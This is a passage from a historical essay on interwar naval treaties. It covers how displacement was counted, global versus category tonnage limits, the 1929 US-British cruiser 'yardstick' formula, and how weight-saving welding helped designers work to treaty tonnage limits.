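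The wording gives this some support. The clause names aircraft carriers as well as capital ships, and the two hulls were already on the slipway when the delegates signed the treaty. Converting a battlecruiser into a carrier could count as reconstruction. It would also have been odd to make the navy finish each ship at 33,000 tons and then dock it again the next year to add the protection the clause allowed.

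The objections are stronger. The treaty had a separate rule for this kind of conversion, which set the limit at 33,000 tons. If every converted carrier could have 3,000 more, the real limit was 36,000, and the drafters could have written that. The allowance also had a known purpose, which Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy* describes as protecting older battleships, designed before the war with little defence against aircraft and submarines.

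It is also doubtful that the 3,000 tons really went into protection. The alternative the designers considered was to halve the engine power, which would have reduced speed by about 7 knots. Without the allowance, the navy might have had to give up machinery, so in that sense the allowance went towards speed. The navy could still assign the 3,000 tons to protection in its accounts, because torpedo protection and armoured decks made up some of each ship's weight.

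The American navy's own summary of the treaties left unclear whether the 3,000-ton allowance for retained carriers could cover weight built in from the start. In the 1935 edition of *Ships' Data*, the Navy Department wrote that 3,000 tons "may be added" to retained capital ships, but that 3,000 tons "may be allowed" for retained carriers. "Allowed" fits weight that was there from the start, and the entry omits the treaty's word "reconstructed". The Navy Department warned that the summary was incomplete and referred readers to the treaties, so the change of verb may mean nothing.

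This reading allowed each ship an extra 3,000 tons, or 9 per cent of its limit. Because the two ships were listed at 33,000 tons each rather than 36,000, the United States also had 69,000 tons of its 135,000-ton allowance left for other carriers, instead of 63,000. No other power challenged the arrangement.

### A favourable reading or a false figure

Whether the omitted weight can be identified is a better test for cheating than how large it is, since the 3,000 tons left out of *Lexington*'s declared figure is a great deal of weight. Adding that protection allowance to the declared 33,000 tons gives 36,000, the ship's actual displacement. Similarly, *Nelson*'s declared 33,500 tons plus the water gives the ship's weight with its torpedo protection filled. A government that rejected the British or American interpretation could still calculate the figure it thought correct.

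No reading of the definition can produce the 35,000 tons stated for *Bismarck*. The ship's standard displacement was about 43,300 long tons, 8,300 more than that figure. Even without ammunition, crew, food, drinking water or water in the boilers, the ship weighed 39,600 tons, so a government could reach 35,000 only by leaving out part of the ship itself.

By this test, the American reading is more respectable than the British one. Anyone who consulted the American books could see from the asterisk that the 33,000 tons was a qualified figure. Britain tried to hide its treatment of the water, which suggests that the Admiralty doubted whether the other powers would accept it. A rival that trusted *Nelson*'s figure without knowing about the water would have been as badly misinformed as if the Admiralty had simply subtracted 2,870 tons.

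## One total for a navy or a limit for each type of ship

The naval powers had agreed on how to measure a ship's tonnage, but they still disagreed about how to limit a whole navy. A treaty could give each state a single total, known as global tonnage, to divide among types of ship as it chose, or a separate total for each type, known as category tonnage. The Washington treaty set totals for capital ships and aircraft carriers but not for smaller ships, so the question was still open when the League of Nations began preparing a general disarmament conference in 1925.

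### What each system permits

Suppose a small naval power has 100,000 tons to spend. It plans 60,000 tons of cruisers at 10,000 tons each, 25,000 tons of destroyers at 1,500 and 15,000 tons of submarines at 1,000. The number of submarines it could build instead depends on the rule:

| Rule | Most submarines possible | Tons left for other ships |
|---|---|---|
| Category tonnage | 15 | 85,000 |
| Categories, with transfers of up to 10 per cent of the receiving category | 16 | 84,000 |
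| Categories, with transfers of up to 10 per cent of the whole fleet | 25 | 75,000 |
| Global tonnage | 100 | 0 |

Global tonnage also has legitimate uses. The planned destroyer allowance covers sixteen ships and leaves 1,000 tons, too little for a seventeenth. If a neighbour began building submarines, this navy might want more destroyers to hunt them. Under a single total, it could give up two cruisers and use their tonnage, plus the spare 1,000 tons, to build fourteen more destroyers. Under fixed categories, it would have to keep to its original plan until the treaty ended.

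This freedom would make defence harder to plan for the neighbour, which would have to prepare for up to a hundred submarines under global tonnage instead of fifteen under category tonnage. It could watch the shipyards, but it could then react only to submarines already under construction.

### The Preparatory Commission, 1926-27

The League's Preparatory Commission for the Disarmament Conference first met at Geneva in May 1926. The United States took part although it was not a League member. The French delegate, Joseph Paul-Boncour, asked for limits on total tonnage. France wanted to keep the right to use its smaller classes of ship "according to her special needs", as the Manawatu Times reported in *Britain Proposes Numerical Limit* (1927).

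The French navy also had a less public reason for wanting global tonnage, according to the military-history website Weapons and Warfare. It would leave room for "surprises", meaning inventions or new types of ship that could make a rival's larger fleet obsolete. This mattered more to a smaller navy. The Washington treaty allowed France a third of Britain's capital-ship tonnage, and a similar ratio in every other category would have made France inferior in all of them. Global tonnage would have let it be strong in at least one type, most likely submarines. Fanning (1994), in *Peace and Disarmament*, calls submarines France's most effective vessel and points out that global tonnage would have let France keep building them while accepting limits on the types in which it lagged.

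That was what worried the British. German submarines had brought the Allies "within measurable distance of defeat" in the First World War, as Hall (1982) put it in *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936*, and only a massive force of destroyers and escorts had contained them. Britain could not decide how many destroyers it needed without knowing how many submarines it might face. Its delegate, Lord Cecil, told the Commission on 12 April 1927 that the French proposals opened a wide door to competition in the size and gun-power of ships, according to a press report, *France a Stumbling Block*. He also thought it vital not to interfere with the Washington settlement.

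The objection about Washington was the weaker of the two, because a global total could apply alongside the existing limits on battleships and carriers, as it did in the League's later draft. But Cecil was right that a total alone would leave each navy guessing what the others would build.

In 1926 a technical subcommittee had voted for the French method, but Britain, the United States, Chile and Argentina filed a minority report. Fanning relates that a Geneva newspaper complained that the majority included Czechoslovakia, which had no navy, and Poland, which had almost none. The vote could not bind the states that owned most of the ships.

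The Commission sought a compromise in April 1927. The Manawatu Times reported that the Swedish delegate suggested a total for every country, additional limits by category for the great powers, and advance publication of all building programmes. Paul-Boncour promised a new proposal. The French compromise kept the single total, but each state would declare how it meant to divide its tonnage and could later move a limited amount from one type to another. Britain kept to its own draft. Italy also refused, because it would not discuss dividing its fleet between home and colonial defence.

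Britain was less attached to separate limits for each type of ship when it wanted flexibility for itself. At the three-power conference in Geneva that summer, its delegation proposed a combined total of 590,000 tons each for Britain and the United States for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, with at most 90,000 tons in submarines. The plan also limited the size and guns of smaller cruisers. The Americans calculated that Britain would use at least 426,000 tons for the seventy cruisers it said it needed, with 120,000 tons in twelve large ships and 306,000 tons in smaller ones. Hall notes that this was more cruiser tonnage than the British Empire already had. With submarines capped, the British were apparently content to put much of the rest under one total.

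### The Anglo-French compromise of 1928

Britain and France tried to settle the matter privately in 1928. The French foreign minister, Aristide Briand, first suggested setting each navy's limit for smaller ships by the length of its sea routes. The First Sea Lord, the head of the British navy, objected that the location of the routes and the volume and nature of the trade mattered as much as length.

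Captain Deluze, a French naval delegate, proposed the idea that succeeded, apparently on his own initiative. Several countries planned to arm merchant ships with 6-inch guns in wartime, so he thought it "obviously impossible" to limit warships with guns of that size or smaller. The British accepted at once, assuming that he spoke for the French government. He did not, and Hall reports that he nearly lost his post, but the French admirals then agreed to much the same terms.

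Under the agreement, which Chilton set out in *The British Chargé (Chilton) to the Secretary of State*, a treaty would limit only four types:

- capital ships
- aircraft carriers above 10,000 tons
- ships of 10,000 tons or less with guns above 6 inches and up to 8
- submarines above 600 tons

The Washington treaty already covered the capital ships and carriers of its five signatories. For cruisers with larger guns and for larger submarines, the disarmament conference would set one maximum for all countries, and each country would declare its own figure within that maximum. Unlike the British version of the note, the French version, *The French Chargé (Sartiges) to the Secretary of State*, states that no limit would apply to any other ship.

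This plan avoided the argument over global and category tonnage by leaving much of the fleet out of the treaty. France could build as many destroyers and small submarines as it liked, and Britain as many 6-inch cruisers, but the treaty would limit 8-inch cruisers, the type the Americans most wanted. Britain had also dropped its demand to count trained army reserves, a concession to France on land forces. Britain did not mention this concession in its note to Washington.

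The American government rejected the plan. The terms were still secret when William Randolph Hearst's *New York American* published a leaked French letter about them on 21 September. Hall thinks accepting the plan would have meant surrendering the whole American position at Washington and Geneva. The plan also had a technical fault. A cruiser with 6-inch guns could weigh as much as one with 8-inch guns, so limiting only the 8-inch ships would have encouraged navies to build large cruisers with smaller guns.

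### The London table

The French compromise of 1927 outlasted the Anglo-French one. In April 1929 the American delegate, Hugh Gibson, told the Preparatory Commission that his government still preferred categories but would consider the French method, together with a formula for weighting cruisers by age and gun. France brought its plan to the London conference in January 1930 as a "transactional" proposal. According to a cable headed *Naval Limitation*, each power would declare a total and a figure for each category, and could then transfer perhaps 10 per cent between categories if it gave notice and made an equal cut elsewhere. A few days later the delegates were discussing whether to allow transfers only between certain types, according to another cable, *Limitation Plan*.

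The treaty they signed in April adopted the narrower version. These are the limits that Article 16 set for 31 December 1936, in long tons of standard displacement, from the text on NavWeaps, with the sums added:

| | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Most ships of that kind | 18 | 15 | 12 |
| Cruisers with smaller guns | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
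| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |
| Sum | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 |

Categories let the negotiators give Japan a different ratio for each type of ship. Japan was allowed 60 per cent of the American tonnage in larger-gunned (8-inch) cruisers, 70 per cent in smaller-gunned cruisers and destroyers, and 100 per cent in submarines, which came to 70 per cent overall. If the treaty had set only an overall total, Japan could have used its submarine tonnage to raise its 8-inch cruisers to 161,100 tons, nearly 90 per cent of the American figure, which the United States would hardly have accepted.

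Article 17 allowed transfers only between smaller-gunned cruisers and destroyers, up to 10 per cent of the receiving category's total. Britain could therefore move 15,000 tons from cruisers into destroyers, enough for ten ships of 1,500 tons, or 19,220 tons the other way. The American figures were 15,000 and 14,350 tons, and the Japanese 10,550 and 10,045. No one could transfer tonnage into submarines or 8-inch cruisers, the two types that had caused most of the trouble.

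For each of its last three 8-inch cruisers that it chose not to build, the United States could instead have 15,166 tons of cruisers with smaller guns. A 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns therefore counted as about 15,000 tons of cruisers with 6-inch guns. The figure was 15,166 because making all three exchanges would bring the American cruiser total to 338,998 tons, two tons less than Britain's 339,000.

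France and Italy did not accept these category totals, and the wider negotiation continued at Geneva. The League of Nations' *Draft Convention* (1930), finished that December, applied the French approach to every state not bound by stricter limits. Each state would have a global total and publish a table showing how it planned to divide that tonnage. It could change the division, up to a set maximum for each type, if it gave notice before laying down the new ships. Navies with larger totals could transfer less, while those of up to about 100,000 tons could transfer tonnage freely among surface ships. Cecil had accepted this last rule a few days earlier, on condition that it excluded submarines, as the Evening Post reported in *Naval Tonnage* (1930).

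The draft met both sides' main concerns quite well, since small navies would have kept their flexibility and rivals would have had warning of any change. But it left each country's tonnage blank, and the disarmament conference that opened in 1932 never agreed on the figures.

### Ships designed to the line

The treaties usually defined the boundaries of each ship category in tons. Negotiators tended to choose limits that suited ships their navies already had, and new ships were then designed to meet those limits.

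The 10,000-ton cruiser is the best-known case. The usual explanation for the Washington limit is that Britain wanted to keep its new *Hawkins* class, designed at 9,750 tons and armed with 7.5-inch guns, though the treaty does not mention the class. The American navy had wanted cruisers of about 10,000 tons since 1920, so the figure suited both countries.

The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, so a navy saved no treaty tonnage by building smaller cruisers. An 8,000-ton ship might also have to fight a 10,000-ton one. Hall, citing a naval annual, reports that by the end of 1926 Britain had eleven 10,000-ton cruisers under construction, Japan six and the United States two, with twelve more authorised or planned among the three.

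Cost, however, favoured separate limits for each type, especially for Britain. The Admiralty considered forty-five cruisers the minimum for protecting trade. With twelve refitting or refuelling at any time, that left about one for every 2,500 miles of route. At Geneva in 1927 the British argued that unless a treaty separated large cruisers from small ones, everyone would build to the higher limit. Their chief delegate, William Bridgeman, admitted that Britain would do the same, and promised to match the Americans' 10,000-ton cruisers "ship for ship", as quoted in Time's *International Cruiser Crux*. Gibson replied that the 7,500-ton cruisers on offer would give the United States "a kitten fleet".

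The London table shows how standard the 10,000-ton cruiser had become. The American allowance for larger-gunned cruisers equals eighteen ships of that size. The British figure matches thirteen such ships and two of the 8,400-ton *York* class, and the Japanese figure matches eight and four of the 7,100-ton *Furutaka* class. By this reckoning, 39 of the 45 ships were at the ceiling. The British fifteen did not include the *Hawkins* class, whose 7.5-inch guns put it in the same category as the newer 8-inch ships. The treaty allowed Britain to dispose of two of the class, *Frobisher* and *Effingham*, in 1936.

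For cruisers with smaller guns, the treaty set a total tonnage but did not lower the 10,000-ton limit on each ship, so navies now had to choose between larger ships and more ships. Britain's 192,200 tons was enough for nineteen ships of 10,000 tons or thirty-two of 6,000.

The Washington treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons built to carry aircraft, so a smaller one did not count towards a navy's carrier tonnage. Japan laid down *Ryujo* in November 1929 to use this exemption. As built, the ship carried 48 aircraft on a standard displacement of about 7,900 long tons. Less than a year after the keel was laid, the London treaty redefined a carrier as any such ship "whatever its displacement". *Ryujo* therefore counted against Japan's 81,000 tons, and Japan was left with a cramped ship that used less of this total than a larger carrier would have, but was not exempt.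 By 1936, after rebuilding, it displaced about 10,400 tons.

The treaty that closed this gap also created another, because a cruiser with a landing deck did not count as a carrier unless it was designed exclusively as one. Each of the three navies could fit such decks on up to a quarter of its cruiser tonnage. For the United States, this was 80,875 tons, equal to more than half its carrier allowance.

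The London treaty also exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less, whatever their speed or weapons. Larger ones, up to 2,000 tons, were exempt only if they had no torpedoes, no more than four guns above 3 inches, none above 6.1, and a design speed of 20 knots or less. The exemption made sense for patrol craft, and it spared governments from declaring every small vessel they owned. But it also meant a fast torpedo boat counted in full toward the treaty limits at 601 tons and not at all at 600. Japan, which had less destroyer tonnage than it wanted, built torpedo boats below 600 tons and armed them so heavily that one, *Tomozuru*, capsized in 1934.

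The negotiators sometimes made exceptions for particular ships. The treaty capped each party's three larger submarines at 2,800 tons, but allowed France one of 2,880 tons that it had already launched. France also had twelve despatch vessels of 644 tons, just too big for the general exemption, so the treaty listed them by name as special vessels that did not count toward the limits.

### No totals after 1936

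The treaty of March 1936 set no total tonnage for a whole navy or for each type of ship. Once Japan had left the conference, the British and Americans had little reason to bind themselves. Any total required governments to agree on how strong each navy should be relative to the others, whereas a limit on the size of a ship could be the same for everyone.

The signatories therefore kept the size limits, but each could now build as many ships as it could afford. They relied more on telling one another what they were building, and the preamble, in the text on NavWeaps, gives "the exchange of information concerning naval construction" as a purpose alongside limitation. The boundaries between types remained, and the one between cruisers and battleships became a wide gap. Until 1943 the signatories could lay down no cruiser above 8,000 tons and no battleship below 17,500 tons, which ruled out a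 large cruiser that could outgun everything built to the old 10,000-ton ceiling.

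## The 1929 formula for comparing unequal cruisers

The United States and Britain failed to agree on cruisers at Geneva in 1927 and were still far apart in 1929. Hall reports that in July of that year the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, counted 402,800 tons of British cruisers in service, under construction or authorised, against about 300,000 tons of American ones. Both governments by then accepted parity, meaning equal strength, but equal tonnage would not necessarily produce it. The American programme consisted mostly of new 10,000-ton ships with 8-inch guns. Most British cruisers were smaller, with 6-inch guns, and many were old. If British cruisers were less effective in battle, ton for ton, than American ones, Britain could have more tonnage without having a stronger fleet.

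The Americans proposed a formula, known as the yardstick, to calculate how much more cruiser tonnage Britain could have. To account for the whole difference in tonnage, the formula would have had to count an average British ton as about three-quarters of an American ton.

### What a smaller gun is worth

Naval officers disagreed about how the 6-inch gun compared with the 8-inch. Rear Admiral William Leahy, the American navy's head of ordnance, testified that a 6-inch shell weighed 105 pounds and an 8-inch shell 260 (U.S. Senate, *London Naval Treaty of 1930*, 1930). He expected a 6-inch gun in a turret to fire six times a minute and an 8-inch gun four times. The 6-inch gun would then deliver 630 pounds of shell a minute against 1,040, or 61 per cent as much. Admiral William Pratt, who commanded the United States Fleet and wanted some 6-inch ships, put the rates at nine and three (Price, *A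 Study of the General Board of the U.S. Navy, 1929-1933*, 1989). At those rates the 6-inch gun would deliver 945 pounds against 780, or 121 per cent as much.

The relative value of the two guns also depended on range. The navy secretary, Charles Francis Adams, told the Senate committee that the 6-inch ship was better inside 10,000 yards and the 8-inch ship at longer ranges. Several officers explained that beyond about 16,000 yards a crew could not see the splashes of its 6-inch shells, and so could not correct its aim. A fleet that expected to fight at night or in fog would therefore value the two guns differently from one that expected to fight in clear weather in the Pacific.

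Many American admirals thought the comparison pointless. Rear Admiral John Chase argued that the only fair method was to give each navy the same tonnage and let it build the ships it needed. Britain had already rejected this at Geneva.

### The search for a formula

In the summer of 1921, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes had already asked the navy's General Board for a yardstick to govern naval limitation. According to *On the General Board of the Navy, Admiral Hilary Jones* (Braisted, 1991), the Board took capital ships as the ultimate measure of naval power and recommended totals of a million tons each for the United States and Britain. Hughes instead proposed to stop building at about half that level, which required a list of ships but no formula.

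Hilary Jones, a retired admiral who had been a delegate at Geneva, revived the idea at a State Department meeting in February 1929. He suggested calculating the value of lighter cruisers with 6-inch guns relative to a standard ship, the 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns. On 22 April Hugh Gibson, the American delegate, announced the plan to the League's Preparatory Commission and said a formula might include age, weight, speed and firepower. Price writes that Gibson had not consulted the Navy Department. According to Fanning, even Jones privately called the proposal "a mess".

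Gibson also told a British official that the formula was "ready in the President's safe". Hall finds no justification for this remark. When the British asked to see the formula in June, Gibson said that President Herbert Hoover had sent it back to the navy for "certain repairs and modifications".

Hoover was in fact still looking for one. The Board, which Adams had asked on 31 May, thought it "improbable" that anyone could calculate a ship's real combat value. If the government insisted, it wanted only age and displacement in the formula, because officers would disagree about how to value anything else. On 14 June Hoover turned to Jones, who supplied this:

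E = D × A × G

E is battle efficiency, D is displacement, A is a factor for age and G is a factor for guns. A is 1 for a new ship and falls by 0.02 a year, to 0.60 at twenty years, the greatest age that Jones allowed. Braisted gives G as 1.00 for 8-inch guns and 0.96 for 6-inch guns. Jones set the two values this close because the lighter gun fired faster and, in his view, was just as effective at normal battle ranges. A twelve-year-old cruiser of 7,050 tons with 6-inch guns would count as 7,050 × 0.76 × 0.96, or about 5,140 tons.

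Stimson tried a simpler rule in July, with a flat discount of 10 per cent between one type of ship and the next. As Hall states the rule, it discounts the larger ships, but in the worked example it discounts the smaller ones, with 8,100 tons of heavy cruiser equal to 9,000 tons of light cruisers or 10,000 tons of destroyers. Stimson probably meant to discount the smaller ships, since in his telegrams later that month he measured every cruiser against the largest. The Board rejected the rule because destroyers and cruisers did different work, and warned that it would leave the United States in "hopeless inferiority".

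On 1 August the Board submitted a formula of its own, which Price prints. It had no gun factor:

E = D × A, where A = 1 − (n − 2)(n + 7)/K

Here n is evidently the ship's age in years, and K is a constant that the Board supplied in a table. Braisted reports that the Board valued a twenty-year-old cruiser at half its original worth, which implies a K of 972. With that value, the two age factors compare as follows:

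| Age in years | Jones | General Board |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 15 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Jones had told Hoover that cruisers deteriorate much faster towards the end of their lives. The Board's curve reflects this better than Jones's own straight line.

### What the British were told

Stimson described the yardstick to London without giving any values. In a telegram of 11 July, printed in the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Dawes)* (1929), he named three factors: displacement, guns and age. He left out protection, speed and habitability as "entirely relative to the other factors", and added that no one should expect "a mathematical nicety". In another telegram at the end of the month, printed under the same title, he proposed the new 10,000-ton, 8-inch cruiser as the standard. The two governments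 would compare their fleets as they would stand in 1936, scrapping cruisers at twenty years. Naval experts would then have to settle only the discounts for age and gun calibre.

These discounts determined the result, and the Americans kept them secret. The British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, had asked for an American officer to come to London to work on the formula with a British officer, but Stimson avoided the request. "We can do little now without the yardstick," MacDonald wrote that month, in a message the State Department printed.

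On 15 August Stimson suggested that 300,000 tons of American cruisers, including twenty-three with 8-inch guns, might equal 330,000 tons of British ones. MacDonald complained on 23 August that the Americans had evidently used a formula to reach this margin, and asked to see it. Britain was to have fifteen 8-inch ships, eight fewer than the United States. MacDonald objected that Stimson counted the eight extra ships and the ten American light cruisers of the *Omaha* class as adding only a tenth to the American fleet's effective strength. He also recalled that Gibson's suggestion in April would have given Britain a far larger margin.

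Fanning reports that MacDonald thought one large cruiser equal to two and a half to four and a half small ones. If a small one was an average British 6-inch cruiser of about 5,500 tons, each of its tons was worth between 0.40 and 0.73 of a ton of the larger ship, well below Jones's figure of 0.96.

Each side therefore had a reason to argue against the ships it preferred. American admirals insisted that the 8-inch cruiser was far superior, but the formula would allow them more tonnage if it rated the 6-inch gun nearly as high. The British wanted small cruisers but stood to gain if the formula rated them low. MacDonald also argued that ships on police work in the colonies were only partly fighting ships. In August the Australian Press Association's *Reduction of Sea Power* relayed a report from Washington that the yardstick might rate such cruisers low. A ship's value would then have depended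 on how its owner planned to use it, which could change quickly.

Some American diplomats expected to settle the formula after the governments had agreed on cruiser numbers. Gibson suggested on 27 June that each government state the fewest cruisers it needed. The two minimums could then count as parity, and "the 'yard-stick' could be made to fit in with the result". According to a later telegram printed by the State Department, MacDonald ruled out any war with the United States and so had no need to balance the two fleets exactly.

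### The White House meeting of 11 September

By early September MacDonald had come down from sixty cruisers to fifty, with a total of 339,000 tons. The General Board accepted that total and asked for the same tonnage for the United States, which would give parity ton for ton without any formula. Its proposed fleet had twenty-one 8-inch cruisers (210,000 tons), the ten *Omahas* (70,500) and eight new 6-inch ships (58,500).

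Price gives the Board's first total as 315,500 tons, but that does not match the ships listed. It exactly matches the same fleet with five new 6-inch ships of 7,000 tons, the number of new ships the Board accepted later that day.

Hoover called the Board to the White House on 11 September and asked why it had not used the yardstick. Jones replied that the Board believed MacDonald had abandoned it. Hoover said MacDonald had not, and told the Board's secretary, Captain Robert Ghormley, to apply it. Adjusting for age and displacement alone reduced the number of new 6-inch ships from eight to five, and including gun calibre reduced it to four and a half. Hoover asked whether twenty-one, ten and four were the correct result, and the officers said they were.

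That afternoon Adams brought the Board a draft telegram stating that the Board accepted these numbers "as representing parity". The members refused, saying they had confirmed the arithmetic but did not believe a formula could determine parity. Late that evening they settled for five new ships, which brought the American total to 315,500 tons against Britain's 339,000. Stimson later recalled that Jones had at one point dismissed the yardstick as camouflage.

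The formula had taken 23,500 tons, or 7 per cent, off the American figure. On average, a British ton counted as 0.93 of an American one. A rough calculation with Jones's factors shows how this could happen. It assumes that the fourteen new British ships were 6,500 tons each, and it estimates average ages at the end of 1936 from when each group of ships entered service or was due to.

| Ships | Tons | Average age | Age factor | Gun factor | Weighted tons |
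|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British, 15 with 8-inch guns | 146,800 | 8 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 123,312 |
| British, 14 new with 6-inch guns | 91,000 | 3 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 82,118 |
| British, 21 older with 6-inch guns | 101,200 | 17 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 64,120 |
| **British total** | **339,000** | | | | **269,550** |
| American, 21 with 8-inch guns | 210,000 | 4 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 193,200 |
| American, 10 *Omahas* | 70,500 | 12 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 51,437 |
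| **American total before new 6-inch ships** | **280,500** | | | | **244,637** |

The United States is 24,913 weighted tons short. If its new 6-inch ships are two years old on average, it needs about 27,000 actual tons of them, or 3.9 ships of 7,000 tons. Without the gun factor, it needs 4.3 ships. Ghormley got four and a half ships with the gun factor and five without it, so these figures are slightly low, but the gun factor has almost the same effect in both calculations.

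Small changes in the factors change the answer considerably. If the older British ships average sixteen years instead of seventeen, the answer rises from 3.9 to 4.2. If the gun factor is 0.80 instead of 0.96, the answer falls to 1.7.

The Spectator (1929) reported surprise in Washington that the tonnage was so high, since parity at that level would require the United States to build more than the fifteen cruisers Congress had authorised that year.

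### The price of three cruisers

The two governments still disagreed about three ships. The Americans wanted twenty-one 8-inch cruisers, but MacDonald would accept only eighteen, with perhaps four more 6-inch ships in place of the other three. The State Department insisted that twenty-one was its minimum, and the Board saw no advantage in arming the three 10,000-ton ships with 6-inch guns instead of 8-inch.

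No formula for comparing the British and American fleets could settle this, because MacDonald was worried about Japan, which wanted 70 per cent of the American number. If the United States built twenty-three of these ships, as it had first proposed, Japan could claim sixteen, one more than Britain would have. With eighteen American ships, Japan's share would be about thirteen.

At the London conference in early 1930, the American delegation gave up the three ships in exchange for more 6-inch tonnage. By then Stimson spoke of "the futility" of the yardstick. Jones, who thought he might have originated it, answered that he had meant it only for particular programmes at a particular time. The treaty allowed the United States eighteen 8-inch cruisers, with the option of replacing up to three of them, each with 15,166 tons of 6-inch ships.

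That option implies an exchange rate between the two types of ship, and so do the earlier offers for the same three cruisers:

| Offer | 8-inch tons given up | 6-inch tons gained | 6-inch tons for each 8-inch ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1929: four more ships of 7,000 tons | 30,000 | 28,000 | 0.93 |
| January 1930: the American delegation's plan | 30,000 | 35,000 | 1.17 |
| April 1930: treaty limits, compared with the Board's September fleet | 30,000 | 38,000 | 1.27 |
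| April 1930: the treaty's option, used in full | 30,000 | 45,498 | 1.52 |

Jones's gun factor would give a rate of 1.04. The guns were no better in April than in September, so the range from 0.93 to 1.52 must reflect bargaining. The 1.52 rate also depended on Britain's cruiser total, which the option was designed to match. If that total had been 330,000 tons instead of 339,000, the United States would have received 12,166 tons for each ship, a rate of 1.22.

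Even so, the option provided a way to compare the two cruiser allowances. At its rate, a ton of 6-inch cruiser counts as 0.66 of a ton of 8-inch cruiser. The American allowance then comes to about 274,600 weighted tons and the British to about 273,500, a difference of less than 0.5 per cent. The totals are close because the United States, if it used the option in full, would have fifteen large cruisers and almost the same tonnage of smaller ones as Britain.

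If Jones's formula had used a gun factor of 0.66 in September, then on the ages assumed above, the twenty-one large cruisers and the *Omahas* would already have counted for more than the whole British cruiser fleet, so the United States could have built no new 6-inch ships.

The option did not satisfy the admirals who opposed the treaty. Admiral Charles Hughes, the chief of naval operations, told senators that the United States would not have parity in tonnage with eighteen 8-inch ships. Rear Admiral Henry Hough objected that it would have the tonnage with fifteen, but in ships that did not suit its needs. Pratt thought that the right to take 339,000 tons without reducing the size of any ship was a better deal than the Board's proposal.

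The treaty set no general rate of exchange. Andrade's *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937* describes a Senate debate in which members asked whether the United States could build more 8-inch cruisers if another power exceeded its limit with 6-inch ones. Adams thought it could, but Pratt disagreed. No government ever tested the question, and it was still unresolved when the treaty expired.

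### Whether a weighted unit could have worked

A unit weighted only for age could probably have worked. Governments knew when each ship had entered service, and Stimson had already proposed a common life of twenty years for cruisers. Jones and the Board differed over how fast a ship lost value, but their disagreement had little effect on the total. For the 101,200 tons of older British ships in the table, the two age factors give results about 3,100 tons apart, less than half the tonnage of one cruiser.

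The gun factor was a harder problem. Leahy's and Pratt's firing rates alone give values from 0.61 to 1.21, though both men served in the same navy. Testing might have narrowed that range, but it would not have resolved the disagreement over where and at what distance the ships would fight. By 1929 each government also knew roughly which ships both sides had or wanted, so it could calculate how many cruisers any proposed factor would allow it. The factor would have been easier to agree on before the building programmes existed, perhaps in 1922, when no navy yet had a fleet of 8-inch treaty cruisers.

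A gun factor would also have encouraged navies to design ships around it. All the versions under discussion were based on the calibre of a ship's guns, not their number or the thickness of its armour. Captain A. H. Van Keuren, an American ship designer, told the delegation in London that the 8-inch cruiser was "an artificial type" that sacrificed protection to speed and heavy guns. Rear Admiral Harry Yarnell, the navy's chief engineer, thought that a 10,000-ton ship could probably carry twelve 6-inch guns and armour against 6-inch shells, more protection than the existing 8-inch ships had. Under Jones's formula, such a ship would have counted as 4 per cent less tonnage than an 8-inch cruiser of the same size. At the rate implied by the 1930 option, fifteen of them would have used about as much of a navy's allowance as ten 8-inch cruisers.

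## How designers got more fighting power from each ton

A designer working to a 10,000-ton limit could not respond to a stronger foreign cruiser by designing a larger one, so the weight for extra guns or armour usually had to come from the hull or the engines. For example, if hull, machinery, crew and stores take up 6,500 tons, 3,500 tons remain for guns, ammunition and armour. Cutting the 6,500 tons by a tenth frees 650 tons, enough to increase the weight of guns, ammunition and armour by 19 per cent.

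Lighter hulls were worth paying for even without a treaty. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Welding versus riveting new construction* (1937) argues against too much welding, but concedes that adding a ton to the hull could raise displacement by two to four tons if the ship was to keep the same fighting qualities. *Nelson* cost about £225 a ton. At that price, saving a ton in the hull let the navy build a smaller ship for £450 to £900 less. Under a treaty limit, no navy could buy the extra displacement at any price, so a ton saved could be worth more.

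### Lighter hulls

Shipyards of the 1920s joined steel plates with rivets. The plates overlapped or met under a covering strip, each frame needed a flange for the rivets to pass through, and the rivet holes weakened the plate. Welding melts the plate edges together, so it needs little of this extra steel. Several of the savings below come from *Early Welding for the Royal Navy*, a history by the naval architect Brown.

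| Ship | Extent of welding | Weight saved |
|---|---|---|
| German armoured ship *Deutschland* | about 90 per cent of the structure | about 500 tons |
| Japanese depot ship *Taigei* | whole hull | about 15 per cent |
| British aircraft carrier *Ark Royal* | about 65 per cent of the structure | about 500 tons |
| British minesweeper *Seagull* | whole hull | about 10 per cent |

The *Deutschland* figure is from a magazine item of the period, *Welding of "Pocket" Battleship Saved 500 Tons for Arms*. The U.S. Naval Institute's engineering analysis *Special characteristics Ersatz Preussen* (1929) estimated a saving of 800 tons for any 10,000-ton vessel, but it included welded parts in the machinery. *Ersatz Preussen* was the ship's name during construction.

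*Seagull* gives the best evidence, because Devonport Dockyard built it in the late 1930s beside a riveted sister, *Leda*, to compare them. But the 10 per cent saving does not measure the effect of welding alone, because *Seagull* also had a different frame arrangement, which probably saved some weight, and *Leda* had welded bulkheads, which narrowed the gap. *Seagull*'s structure weighed 313 tons at launch, so the saving was about 35 tons.

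Engineers disagreed about the 
time, cost and quality of welded construction. The Naval Institute's 1937 critic thought a welded destroyer hull would take six months, whereas wartime yards had riveted one in thirty days, and complained that thin welded plates warped. *Ark Royal*'s builders found welding slightly more expensive than riveting. But the British cruiser designer Lillicrap pointed out that if welded work cost about the same per ton, a lighter hull would cost less in total. The welded *Seagull* cost less than the riveted *Leda*, though the accounts left out the school that trained the welders.

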